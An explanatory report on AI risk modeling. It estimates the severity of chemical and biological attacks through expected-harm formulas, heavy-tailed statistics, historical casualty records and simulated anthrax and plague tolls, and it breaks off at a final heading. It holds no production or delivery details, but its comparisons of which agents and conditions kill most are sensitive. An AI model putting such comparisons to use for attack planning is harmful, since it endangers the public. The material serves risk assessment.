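# Estimating the severity of AI-enabled attacks: casualties, economic damage and heavy-tailed harm

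## How the size of an attack enters a risk estimate

An AI-enabled attack is one in which people use an artificial intelligence system for part of the work, such as gathering information, planning or writing software. Companies that build these systems, governments that regulate them and insurers that cover losses all need to estimate how much harm such attacks could do. Most of the concern is about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The expected harm depends on how often attacks succeed and on their severity, meaning the deaths, illness or financial loss that one successful attack causes. The same kind of attack might kill nobody on one occasion and hundreds on another, so an estimate of severity has to cover the range of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

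### Expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the product of three terms: how often someone sets off a chain of events that could end in harm, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. For attacks over one year this becomes

expected harm = attacks attempted per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success.

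If attackers make 200 attempts a year, one in twenty succeeds, and each success kills ten people, the expected harm is 200 × 0.05 × 10 = 100 deaths a year. This is the average over a very large number of similar years, and the toll in any single year may be far from 100.

Analysts divide the terms in different ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses four factors because it separates the number of attackers from the number of attacks each one launches. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common danger levels across AI companies, does the multiplication separately for each type of attacker and method, then adds the results. It measures cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties.

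The three terms count equally in the arithmetic, but the evidence for them is very uneven. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues break the probability of success into six stages and discuss each one, but they give no number for harm per success because they judge the evidence too limited.

The hard part of using this formula is finding the average harm per success, as a model from insurance shows. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic AI risk, starts from this model, the compound Poisson process. Events occur at random around a steady average rate, each event's loss is drawn from a probability distribution, and the total for a period is the sum of the losses. Over a long enough time, the yearly average settles at the rate multiplied by the mean loss, which is the formula above. Over a short time, it can be very far from that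 value, depending on the shape of the loss distribution. The model also needs the mean loss to be finite. The paper states this assumption explicitly, but some distributions of harm do not satisfy it.

### Limited and pandemic-class attacks

The severity of an attack on people depends most on whether the harm spreads from person to person. A limited attack harms only those directly exposed, so the deaths can't exceed the number of people within reach. Examples are chemical attacks and attacks with a disease such as anthrax, which very rarely passes between people. A pandemic-class attack spreads well beyond those first exposed and could kill up to some fraction of the world's population.

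Official and company definitions of catastrophe span the two classes. California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. A large attack in the limited class could reach that. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has an upper biological threshold that refers to damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19", a disease that killed millions. The death tolls in these two definitions differ by a factor of around 100,000, so the word "catastrophic" is little help in choosing the figure for the last term of the formula.

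### A quiet century

Take two sources of harm. Small attacks succeed ten times a year and kill ten people each, for 100 expected deaths a year. A deliberate pandemic strikes once in 1,000 years on average and kills 10 million, for 10,000 expected deaths a year. The total is 10,100, and the pandemic supplies 99% of it. (The figures are invented for the arithmetic.)

A century of records would always give the wrong estimate of this total. The chance that 100 years pass without the pandemic is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. Without the pandemic, the records show roughly 1,000 attacks and 10,000 deaths, an average of 100 deaths a year, which is too low by a factor of 100. In most of the remaining centuries the pandemic happens once, and the average comes out near 100,100 deaths a year, which is too high by a factor of ten. It would take about 3,000 years of records to have a 95% chance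 of seeing even one such pandemic.

A century without the pandemic is also weak evidence of how rare it is. The chance of such a century would be 61% if the true rate were one pandemic in 200 years, and 99% if it were one in 10,000 years. Yet expected deaths from the pandemic differ fiftyfold between those rates, at 50,000 a year and 1,000 a year. Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

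The example also shows that the pandemic's rate and death toll need more precise estimates than the number of small attacks. Doubling either the rate or the death toll almost doubles the total, while doubling the number of small attacks raises it by 1%.

Estimates based on experts' typical values can miss extreme outcomes. Murray and colleagues collect a best guess, a low bound and a high bound for each term in the estimate. They acknowledge that the bounds describe uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes. They write that the method probably understates total risk where extreme events are common, and they recommend modeling the extremes separately.

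Rare events need not account for most of the harm in every domain. In the cyber model of Anterola and colleagues, cheap and frequent crime such as phishing and email fraud accounts for about 73% of the harm that AI adds, $49.65 billion out of $67.90 billion a year. But the central calculation uses one fixed harm per success for each type of attack, and the baseline figures behind it were chosen to add up to an assumed world total of $500 billion. Anterola and colleagues themselves describe the dominance of small crime as a modelling choice, so it is weak evidence on whether rare cyber disasters matter more.

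### The exceedance curve

An average doesn't show how likely the largest events are, so analysts of extreme events use the exceedance probability, which is the chance that an event does at least a given amount of harm. A plot of that chance against the amount of harm is called an exceedance curve. It starts at 1 for the smallest event covered and falls or stays level as the harm grows. In the invented example, it stays at 1 up to ten deaths, drops to about 1 in 10,000, and stays there up to 10 million deaths. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman prefers this kind of plot to a histogram, because a histogram's bars for the largest events contain few events or none, so their heights vary erratically. The exceedance curve uses every event without grouping them into bars.

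Multiplying the curve by the number of successful attacks per year gives the yearly rate of attacks at or above each size, which connects the curve to the expected-harm formula.

The simplest curve for harms that range over many powers of ten is the Pareto form:

P(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^(−α), for x of at least m.

Here X is the harm of one event, m is the smallest event covered, and α, the tail exponent, sets how fast the curve falls. An event ten times as large is 10 times as rare with α = 1, 25 times as rare with α = 1.4, and 100 times as rare with α = 2. The same factor applies at every size, whether harm rises from 10 deaths to 100 or from 10,000 to 100,000, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

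The mean follows from the curve, because the average of any quantity that cannot be negative equals the area under its exceedance curve. Every event does at least m, which contributes an area of m. Beyond m the area is m/(α − 1), provided α is above 1. The two add up to

mean = αm/(α − 1).

If α is 1 or less, the area beyond m grows without limit and the mean is infinite. This is because each tenfold band of harm (10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000, and so on) contributes 10^(1 − α) times as much to the mean as the band below it. When α is 1.4, that factor is about 0.4, so the contributions shrink toward zero. When α is 1, every band contributes the same amount, and when α is below 1, each band contributes more than the last.

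The median, the size that half of all events exceed, is found by setting the curve equal to one half. This gives 2^(1/α) × m, which is finite for every α. The table gives the mean, the median and two measures of the extremes for attacks that kill at least ten people (m = 10).

| Tail exponent α | Median deaths | Mean deaths | Share of all deaths from the worst 1% of attacks | Chance that an attack kills 1,000 or more |
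|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15 | 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.4 | 16 | 35 | 27% | 1 in 630 |
| 1.1 | 19 | 110 | 66% | 1 in 160 |
| 0.8 | 24 | infinite | approaches 100% as the record grows | 1 in 40 |

The median attack kills between 13 and 24 people in every row, while the mean runs from 15 deaths to infinity. The median alone is therefore not enough to tell the rows apart. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives a familiar example of an uninformative mean. The mean population of a city, town or village in the United States was 8,226 in the 2000 census, but a large part of the population lived in cities several orders of magnitude larger.

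Newman explains an infinite mean as a description of what happens when sampling is repeated. Any list of real attacks has a finite average, but the next sample may give a very different one, and averages tend to rise as samples grow. This is because of the largest event. Among n events, the largest is roughly the size that any one event has a 1/n chance of exceeding, which is m × n^(1/α). With α = 0.8, a hundredfold increase in the number of events makes the largest one about 300 times bigger, so it grows faster than the list and pulls the average up. No attack can kill more people than exist, so the infinite mean is a property of the formula, and any real estimate needs an upper limit.

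The variance, which measures the spread around the mean, is infinite whenever α is 2 or less. For α between 1 and 2 the mean is finite, but the average of the observed data approaches it slowly. Halving the error takes about eleven times as many observations when α = 1.4, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI systems that act on their own, warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers make little effort to control extreme risks. Insurers would then have to hold much more capital for the same expected loss. If the tails are heavy enough, selling more policies no longer spreads the risk, because one loss can outweigh all the rest.

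Extrapolating a Pareto distribution far beyond the data is risky. If there are ten successful attacks a year, each killing at least ten people, a tail exponent of α = 1.4 implies an attack that kills at least 10 million about once in 25 million years, while α = 0.8 implies one about every 6,300 years. Neither figure deserves much trust if the exponent was estimated from limited attacks such as bombings or gas releases, because an epidemic grows through contagion and those attacks do not.

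Pareto curves are only one kind of heavy tail, a pattern in which the few largest events cause much of the total harm. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve, as another prominent example, and reports that actuaries use it for motor claims and the Pareto for fire claims. A lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail, so its mean is always finite. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, avoids the term "heavy tails" as ambiguous and reserves "fat tails" for the extreme cases. According to Clauset and colleagues, it is rarely if ever possible to prove from data that a quantity follows a power law, the general name for the Pareto pattern. Analysts can usually say only that the data are consistent with one, and often only above some minimum size.

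### Two ways of quoting an exponent

Published exponents follow one of two conventions, and confusing them causes serious errors. Some describe the exceedance curve, as α does above. Others describe the probability density, which gives the chance that harm falls in a narrow band around x. Adding up the density over all sizes from x upward gives the exceedance probability and lowers the exponent by one, so a density that falls as x^(−2.5) has an exceedance curve that falls as x^(−1.5).

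Statistical papers on power laws often report the density exponent and also write it as α. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) reports a density exponent of 2.4, with an uncertainty of 0.1, for terrorist attacks that killed at least ten people. Subtracting 1 gives the exceedance exponent, α = 1.4. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* defines its "tail index" on the exceedance probability, so its values need no conversion.

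Reading 2.4 as an exceedance exponent would cut the mean in the table from 35 deaths to 17 and the chance of 1,000 or more deaths from 1 in 630 to 1 in 63,000. This mistake understates the probability of an event of size x or larger by a factor of x/m, where m is the minimum size, so the error grows in proportion to the size of the event.

The thresholds for infinite mean and variance also differ by 1 between the two exponents. Newman shows that the mean is infinite when the density exponent is 2 or below, and the variance is infinite when it is 3 or below. The corresponding thresholds for the exceedance exponent are 1 and 2. Clauset and Woodard's density exponent of 2.4 therefore implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. They remark that the variance is infinite when their exponent is under 2, which is true but easy to misread as meaning that it is finite at 2.4.

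## What chemical and biological attacks have actually done

Outside war, only a handful of documented chemical and biological attacks have hurt anyone, which leaves very few points for an exceedance curve. The death counts for these attacks are mostly firm, but published injury counts for the same event can differ by a factor of nearly five.

### Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour on March 20, 1995.

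The Matsumoto attack killed eight people. Japan's Ministry of Justice puts the number of injured at about 140, based on criminal trial records. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a review of emergency treatment, reports that 272 people were treated on the day of the attack. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure of about 660 injured. Some variation is expected because a first-day count misses people who sought help later and a trial may not cover every victim. But depending on the source, the estimated number of injured per death in this one attack ranges from 18 to 83.

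Even the death toll of the Tokyo subway gassing differs between sources. Byers (2014) gives 12 in *Deliberate chemical attack*, while Sugiyama and colleagues use the police figure of 13. According to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, a 14th victim died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects.

The number of injured depends on what counts as an injury. Sugiyama and colleagues report that 6,226 people filed injury reports with the police. Byers counts 54 survivors who were severely affected by the gas, 980 who were moderately affected, and more than 5,000 others who sought medical help. So about one in six of the "6,000 injured" were moderately or severely affected, and about one in a hundred severely.

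The Tokyo sarin attack also injured medical staff who treated the victims but had been nowhere near the trains. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* reports that 110 of the 749 people affected at St. Luke's Hospital on the first day were medical staff. Sarin is not contagious, so the attack was still limited.

Most victims had mild poisoning, and in most of them the symptoms reportedly cleared within a month. But Sugiyama and colleagues found lasting complaints among 747 survivors who answered a yearly questionnaire at least once between 2000 and 2009. Five years after the attack, 79% said that their eyes tired easily, and 78% still said so after fourteen years. Over the whole period, about 35% scored above the threshold for a posttraumatic stress response. The respondents were only 12% of the survivors and reported their own symptoms. They also came through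 a support organization, which people in poor health had more reason to contact. The number of survivors with such a stress response would be roughly 2,200 if the respondents were typical, but about 260 if nobody else had one.

### Biological attacks by groups

Aum Shinrikyo also tried to use biological weapons, and failed every time. The main study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), was written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and draws on interviews with senior cult members, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarizes the findings. The cult tried to spread botulinum toxin in 1990 and 1993, and anthrax in 1993. Some birds and pets may have died, but no person appears to have been harmed. The authorities did not notice the 1990 attempts. In 1993 neighbors complained of a foul smell and the police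 took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

The implications of this are disputed. Aum was rich, it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and the head of its biological program had done doctoral studies in virology. Its failure suggests that biological attacks are harder than people often assume. Bleek accepts that, but he blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task and warns that a later group could be less inept. One such odd case can't settle how much each explanation matters.

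Aum Shinrikyo's biological attempts failed, so in an estimate of expected harm they count toward the probability that an attempt succeeds. Averaging their zero casualties into the severity figure as well would lower the estimate twice for the same failures.

Of the biological attacks that succeeded, the one with the most victims killed nobody. In September and October 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon, the Rajneeshees, contaminated restaurant food in the town of The Dalles with salmonella. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) counts 751 people with gastroenteritis. Doctors and patients reported most of the cases without investigators actively searching for them, so the count probably misses mild illness. It also includes people who met a clinical definition without a laboratory test, a few of whom may have had something else.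 *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a later review, describes a pregnant woman who gave birth to a baby in septic shock. Both barely survived, so it was partly luck that nobody died.

The most reliable casualty count is for the anthrax letters mailed to American news organizations and two senators in 2001. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases and five deaths. Eleven people had the inhaled form of the disease, including all five who died, and the other eleven had the skin form. Health agencies in all 50 states searched for cases, and the investigators defined in advance what evidence a case needed. Four of the skin cases were classed only as "suspected", so a strict count is 18. The 22 cases exclude a laboratory worker who handled samples from the investigation and caught the skin form the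 following year.

Most victims of the 2001 anthrax letters were not the sender's intended targets. Twelve of the 22 victims handled mail for a living. Of the five who died, two were postal workers, one was a photo editor at a Florida media company, one worked in a New York hospital's supply room, and one was a 94-year-old retired woman in Connecticut.

Treatment probably kept the toll down. After staff in a Senate office opened one of the letters, doctors quickly gave preventive drugs to those exposed. Investigators took nasal swabs from 625 people who might have breathed in spores in that building, and 28 swabs were positive. None of the 22 patients worked in the Senate office. Recorded tolls depend on the response as well as the attack, and the same release could have killed more people where treatment was slower.

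### The Sverdlovsk accident

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. The release was an accident, but it is the best evidence of what airborne anthrax does to an unwarned city. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, it is the only well-documented accident in a state weapons program since 1975, although others almost certainly happened.

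Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the death toll from grave markers, autopsy notes, partial hospital lists, interviews with survivors and relatives, and a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up to compensate families. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not show anthrax and added one unidentified man, which gave 66 deaths. They could document only 11 survivors.

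Other sources give different totals. Soviet physicians described 96 cases and 64 deaths. In *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) cite a witness estimate of about 105 deaths and an article that put the toll as high as 1,000. They conclude that the true number remains unknown.

The overlap between the lists makes a total of 1,000 deaths very unlikely. The hospital lists that Meselson and colleagues obtained showed 48 deaths, and 46 of those names were also on the compensation list. If the compensation list held only 68 of 1,000 dead, a separate list of 48 would share about three names with it. An overlap of 46 implies a total of about 71. This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, but they may not be, because a death that officials hid completely would be missing from both. Any missing deaths are most likely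 to be from the military compound where the leak began, because the researchers did no interviews there.

The number of survivors is much less certain, and the estimated death rate depends on it. The rate is 86% if 11 patients survived and 67% if 32 did, as in the Soviet account. Among patients with inhaled anthrax in 2001, 45% died. Better treatment may explain part of the difference, but the American search was also more likely to find people who recovered.

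Most people in the path of the release did not fall ill. Meselson and colleagues estimate that 1% to 2% of the workers at a ceramics factory downwind got anthrax. Dhawan and colleagues repeat an account in which most of the exposed workers died within a week. That account does not fit the estimate, or the fact that new cases appeared for nearly six weeks.

### Attacks by states

Attacks by governments have caused the largest death tolls. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons. The most commonly cited estimates are 3,200 to 5,000 dead and 7,000 to 10,000 injured. Even the lower death estimate is more than 100 times the 27 deaths from the attacks by groups described above.

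In August 2013 a sarin attack hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The United States, Britain and France held the Syrian government responsible, and Syria denied it. The United States put the dead at 1,429. French intelligence counted at least 281 in videos of the victims. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, reported about 3,600 patients and 355 deaths at three hospitals it supported. The two smaller counts cover only victims on film or in particular hospitals, so they are compatible with the American figure, but the total remains uncertain by a factor of up to five.

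Video is an especially poor basis for counting casualties. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* includes a study of the Syrian attack that used YouTube footage and found 130 casualties, 97% of them male. Gas in a residential area at night affects both sexes, so the sample must reflect who appeared on camera.

War also makes deaths hardest to count in the largest attacks. Police, courts and hospitals kept working after the Tokyo attack, and each produced its own record, whereas Halabja had just changed hands and Ghouta was under siege. An uncertainty of 1,000 deaths at either place is far larger than the deaths from all the group attacks combined.

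### Injuries per death

Analysts sometimes want to estimate deaths from a casualty figure, or the reverse, but the ratio between the two is not fixed across the recorded cases.

| Event | Deaths | Survivors ill or injured | Survivors ill or injured per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dalles, 1984 | 0 | 751 | no deaths |
| Tokyo, 1995 | 12 to 14 | 5,500 to 6,200 | 390 to 520 |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | 8 | 140 to 660 | 18 to 83 |
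| Ghouta, 2013 (three hospitals) | 355 | about 3,200 | 9 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | 17 | 3 |
| Halabja, 1988 | 3,200 to 5,000 | 7,000 to 10,000 | 1.4 to 3 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 (accident) | 64 to 66 | 11 to 32 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

Injuries far outnumbered deaths in the sarin and salmonella attacks on civilians in peacetime. At Sverdlovsk, investigators found more deaths than survivors, and five of the 11 people with inhaled anthrax in 2001 died. Part of the variation comes from how cases are counted, since a police force that accepts reports from anyone who felt unwell will record many mild cases.

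Ranking attacks and accidents by casualties instead of deaths can reverse their order. Anterola and colleagues measure biological harm in casualties, and by that measure The Dalles was about ten times as severe as Sverdlovsk, although nobody died in The Dalles and at least 64 people died in Sverdlovsk.

### Bombs, guns and the databases

*Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* lists 779 attacks of all kinds, which killed 1,123 people and wounded 9,061, an average of 1.4 deaths and 11.6 injuries per attack. Explosives were the main weapon in 308 attacks and incendiary devices in 260. The deadliest attack was the 2009 violence in Urumqi, China, which killed 184 people and which many accounts describe as a riot.

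In the paper's data, the Tokyo subway attack caused 5,500 injuries, 61% of all the wounded in 51 years. Without it, the average falls from 11.6 injuries per attack to 4.6, while the average number of deaths barely changes. The injury count also depends on the source. The police total for Tokyo is about 700 higher than the paper's, a difference larger than the highest count of injured for the Matsumoto attack.

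Chemical and biological weapons have not given groups an advantage in killing. In 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway with a bomb and guns, almost three times the combined toll of Matsumoto, Tokyo and the anthrax letters. Bleek notes that his manifesto advocated biological weapons, but no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. The hijackers of September 11, 2001, killed almost 3,000 people without chemical or biological weapons.

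The usual source for worldwide counts is the Global Terrorism Database, built by researchers at the University of Maryland, which starts in 1970. It covers only violence by non-state attackers, so it excludes Halabja and Ghouta. It also leaves out plots that never reached an attempt. A separate Maryland database on violent non-state actors and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons does include plots and efforts to obtain materials. It can help estimate how often groups try, but nobody knows how many people a foiled plot would have killed.

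### Missing attacks and missing attackers

Some attacks are missing from the records because nobody recognized them. The outbreak in The Dalles looked like ordinary food poisoning, and epidemiologists found errors in food handling that could have made it worse. Only a later criminal investigation showed that it was deliberate. Aum's biological attempts were discovered because the cult later killed people with sarin. Even then, according to Bleek, the Japanese authorities were less interested in the biological program because it had caused no casualties.

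Leaving out unnoticed attacks, which are mostly small, makes the average attack look worse than it was, while leaving out foiled attacks, which could have been large, makes it look milder. The size of either effect is unknown.

No known attack by a non-state group has started an epidemic that spread widely from person to person, and the death tolls of more limited attacks are no substitute for that missing data. Laboratory accidents show that human error can start such an epidemic. Dhawan and colleagues list 70 reported laboratory escapes between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. Their most far-reaching example is the H1N1 influenza that reappeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 and then spread around the world. They attribute it to a laboratory accident, a view that became widely accepted around 2010. The strain was mild and estimates of its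 deaths vary widely, so the episode shows how far a release can spread but gives little indication of how many people a more dangerous one would kill.

The successful attacks by groups also come from only three sources, and two of them do not seem to have been trying to kill as many people as possible. The Rajneeshees were in conflict with local officials over an election and chose an illness that rarely kills. The anthrax mailer told readers of the first letters to take penicillin and named the disease in the later ones, which gave doctors a warning. Aum did want mass deaths, but it had the skills and tools of the early 1990s. None of the three shows how much harm a competent attacker seeking mass deaths could do today.

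## What simulations of chemical and biological attacks predict

Governments use simulations to estimate how many people a competent attack could kill (modeled lethality), as distinct from how many people past attacks have killed (realized lethality). For an airborne anthrax attack on a city, published estimates range from 13,000 deaths and injuries to 3 million deaths. The closest real event, the Sverdlovsk leak, killed about 66 people.

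### How a casualty model works

In its simplest form, a casualty model multiplies three quantities:

deaths = people exposed × chance that an exposed person falls ill × chance that a sick person dies.

If an attack exposes 100,000 people, one in ten of them falls ill, and half of the sick die, the death toll is 5,000. Errors in these three figures multiply, so if each is double the true value, the estimated death toll is eight times the true one.

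Full models repeat this calculation for many groups of people, because exposure differs from place to place and the chance of illness rises with exposure. *Emergency response to an anthrax attack* (Wein, Craft and Kaplan, 2003) links models of how the agent spreads through the air, how likely people of each age are to be infected at a given dose, how the disease progresses, and how people queue for antibiotics and hospital care.

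The queues matter because treatment works best early. *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* describes the stages of anthrax that such models use. An infected person first has a mild illness, which treatment can cure. Without treatment, it becomes severe after a delay that varies from person to person. The paper's model assumes that everyone who reaches the severe stage dies within a day, treated or not, so with each day of waiting, more people become too ill for treatment to save them.

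A model of a contagious disease also needs the reproduction number, the average number of people one sick person infects. Suppose an attack infects 1,000 people. If the reproduction number is 0.8, the outbreak dies out after about 5,000 cases. If it is 2, the number of new cases doubles with every round of infection until immunity or the public response slows the spread. The response includes isolation, vaccination and people choosing to stay home, and modelers have to guess how quickly it would take effect.

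Small errors in the reproduction number can cause large errors in predicted cases. Ten rounds of infection multiply new cases by about 1,000 if the reproduction number is 2, and by about 6,300 if it is 2.4. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, argue for this reason against basing precautions on the average result of an epidemic model.

### Anthrax and nerve agents

The longest-lasting estimates come from a 1970 report by the World Health Organization (WHO). In January 1969, the United Nations asked WHO to help a group of experts report on the effects of chemical and biological weapons. According to WHO's *Public health response to biological and chemical weapons* (2004), its consultants then expanded their contribution into the separate 1970 report.

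The 1970 report estimated the harm from attacking a city of 500,000 people with each of seven diseases. An Oregon public health newsletter, the CD Summary, reprints the results. Estimated deaths ranged from 150 to 95,000, a factor of more than 600, while the number incapacitated ranged only from 35,000 to 125,000. Anthrax was highest on both measures. Counting the dead and incapacitated together as casualties would hide most of the difference in deaths, as it does for The Dalles and Sverdlovsk.

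*Anthrax as a Biological Weapon* summarizes another WHO scenario, in which a release in a city of 5 million causes 250,000 casualties, of whom 100,000 would die without treatment. The city is ten times larger than in the previous scenario but the death toll is only 5% higher, presumably because the toll depends on how many people are in the path of the release. *Insects as disease vectors*, a 2025 review, repeats the 100,000 deaths but incorrectly gives the number of people affected as 500,000.

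*Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, estimates that one anthrax attack on a city would kill 130,000 to 3 million people and one sarin attack 300 to 8,000. For comparison, it cites an estimate of 470,000 deaths from a one-megaton hydrogen bomb over Detroit. The anthrax and sarin figures assume that nobody has any protection and that the attackers deliver the agent very efficiently. OTA calls the assumptions "somewhat arbitrary" and offers the results as a basis for comparing types of weapon.

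Much of the range in the OTA estimates comes from the weather. The anthrax toll varies by a factor of about seven across the three kinds of weather OTA considered. Within each kind, the highest figure is about three times the lowest because OTA used a low and a high population density. The ranges therefore don't account for uncertainty about the disease, the delivery or the medical response.

Wein and colleagues simulated an anthrax attack on a city of 10.8 million people. Webb (2003), in *A silent bomb*, a commentary on their paper, wrote that earlier opinions on anthrax had ranged "from dire to dismissive" and that nobody had analyzed its destructive potential rigorously. The simulated attack infects 1.49 million people. In the base case, the response starts 48 hours after the release and 123,400 people die, or 8.3% of those infected. The death rate is low because most infected people get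 antibiotics before they fall ill.

CIDRAP News' *Advance distribution of antibiotics called key to combating anthrax attack* (2003) reports the results of simulations that varied the response to the same attack.

| Response to the same attack | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Base case | 123,400 |
| Nobody waits for antibiotics | slightly over 62,000 |
| 2,800 extra hospital staff, with patients sorted by symptoms and age | about 62,000 |
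| 8,500 extra hospital staff, with patients sorted by symptoms and age | about 12,000 |
| Nobody waits for hospital care, with patients sorted by symptoms or age | fewer than 300 |

The predicted toll of the same simulated anthrax attack varies by a factor of more than 400, depending on the response. Hospital staffing makes the most difference, but reaching the lowest figure would require 75 times as many workers trained to care for anthrax patients. Sorting patients without adding staff lowers the toll by only a few percent. CISAC's *Unready for Anthrax* emphasizes the high end of the range. It predicts more than 100,000 deaths even if doctors diagnose the first cases early and antibiotics are widely distributed, because too few people would get the drugs in time.

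The estimate of fewer than 300 deaths seems too low. *Transboundary Diseases and One Health Approach Implications for Global Health Threats* puts the death rate from inhaled anthrax at about 45% even with intensive treatment. At that rate, 300 deaths would mean that fewer than 700 of the 1.49 million people infected became sick, even though the response does not begin for two days. The 45% rate matches the one among the few patients in 2001, and patients who reached hospital sooner might do better. But the model's best case depends on hospital care working far better than it has so far.

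Later simulations also found that delay was decisive. *Early Detection, Quick Response are Key to Defense Against Anthrax Attack*, in Infection Control Today, describes one by Nathaniel Hupert of Weill Cornell Medical College in which an attack affects more than a million people and a delay of more than three days overwhelms the hospitals.

Official planning figures can be much lower. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) reproduces a list of scenarios that the US government used to prepare for disasters. The anthrax attack on that list causes 13,000 deaths and injuries combined, about a tenth of the number of deaths in Wein and colleagues' base case.

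### Attacks that spread

Models of pandemic-class attacks are harder to check, because no known attack has started a widespread epidemic. The 1970 WHO report modeled a plague attack on a city of 5 million. According to a National Academies report's summary of that scenario, 150,000 people fall ill and 36,000 die in the first wave. Person-to-person spread then adds 500,000 cases and 100,000 deaths, so it causes nearly three-quarters of the deaths.

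A war game about a smallpox attack on Oklahoma City gave a larger toll, with over 3 million people infected and over 1 million dead within three months, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*. A war game is weaker evidence than a simulation run many times, because it follows a single course of events that its designers chose in advance to challenge the players.

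In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers an individual or very small group that releases an engineered virus. He estimates a chance of about 20% (range 10% to 40%) that the release grows into an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths (range 100,000 to 10 million) if it does. Multiplying the central figures gives an average of about 500,000 deaths per release, though four releases in five would kill relatively few people. These estimates are informed judgments based on case studies, comparisons with other fields and expert opinion, not the output of an epidemic simulation.

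Official scenarios do not always exaggerate deaths. The US government's list includes a natural influenza pandemic that kills 87,000 people, evidently counting only Americans. COVID-19 later killed more than a million people in the United States.

### Modeled and realized tolls compared

The table sets each modeled toll against the nearest real event.

| Modeled attack | Modeled toll | Nearest real event | Realized toll | Modeled ÷ realized |
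|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax, US planning list | 13,000 deaths and injuries | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 77 to 96 cases | 140 to 170 |
| Anthrax, WHO (1970), city of 500,000 | 95,000 deaths | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 66 deaths | about 1,400 |
| Anthrax, Wein and colleagues, base case | 123,400 deaths | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 66 deaths | about 1,900 |
| Anthrax, OTA | 130,000 to 3 million deaths | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 66 deaths | 2,000 to 45,000 |
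| Nerve agent, US planning list | 5,700 deaths | Tokyo, 1995 | 12 to 14 deaths | 410 to 480 |
| Sarin, OTA | 300 to 8,000 deaths | Ghouta, 2013 | 281 to 1,429 deaths | 0.2 to 28 |

The modeled and actual ranges overlap only in the last row. The Ghouta attack used military weapons against people with little protection, which is close to what OTA assumed. The 3,200 to 5,000 deaths at Halabja also fall within OTA's sarin range, although that attack involved more than one delivery. The models of chemical weapons therefore seem roughly right for attacks by armies. In the nerve-agent row, the planning scenario assumes that 95% of the people in the targeted buildings die and only 300 people are injured, whereas the Tokyo attack injured hundreds of people for each one it killed.

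None of these ratios can be used to correct another simulation, because the modeled and real events differed in size as well as in outcome. Industrial chemical accidents allow a fairer test because investigators can estimate how much escaped. Widely used models predicted far more casualties than occurred in several rail accidents that released chlorine in rural areas. *Modeling Dispersion from Chemicals Released After a Train Collision in Graniteville* reports nine deaths and more than 500 injuries in one such accident, in South Carolina in 2005. Possible reasons for the overestimates include poor information about the accidents, errors in modeling how the gas escaped and spread, and uncertainty about where people were and how they moved.

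### What Sverdlovsk can calibrate

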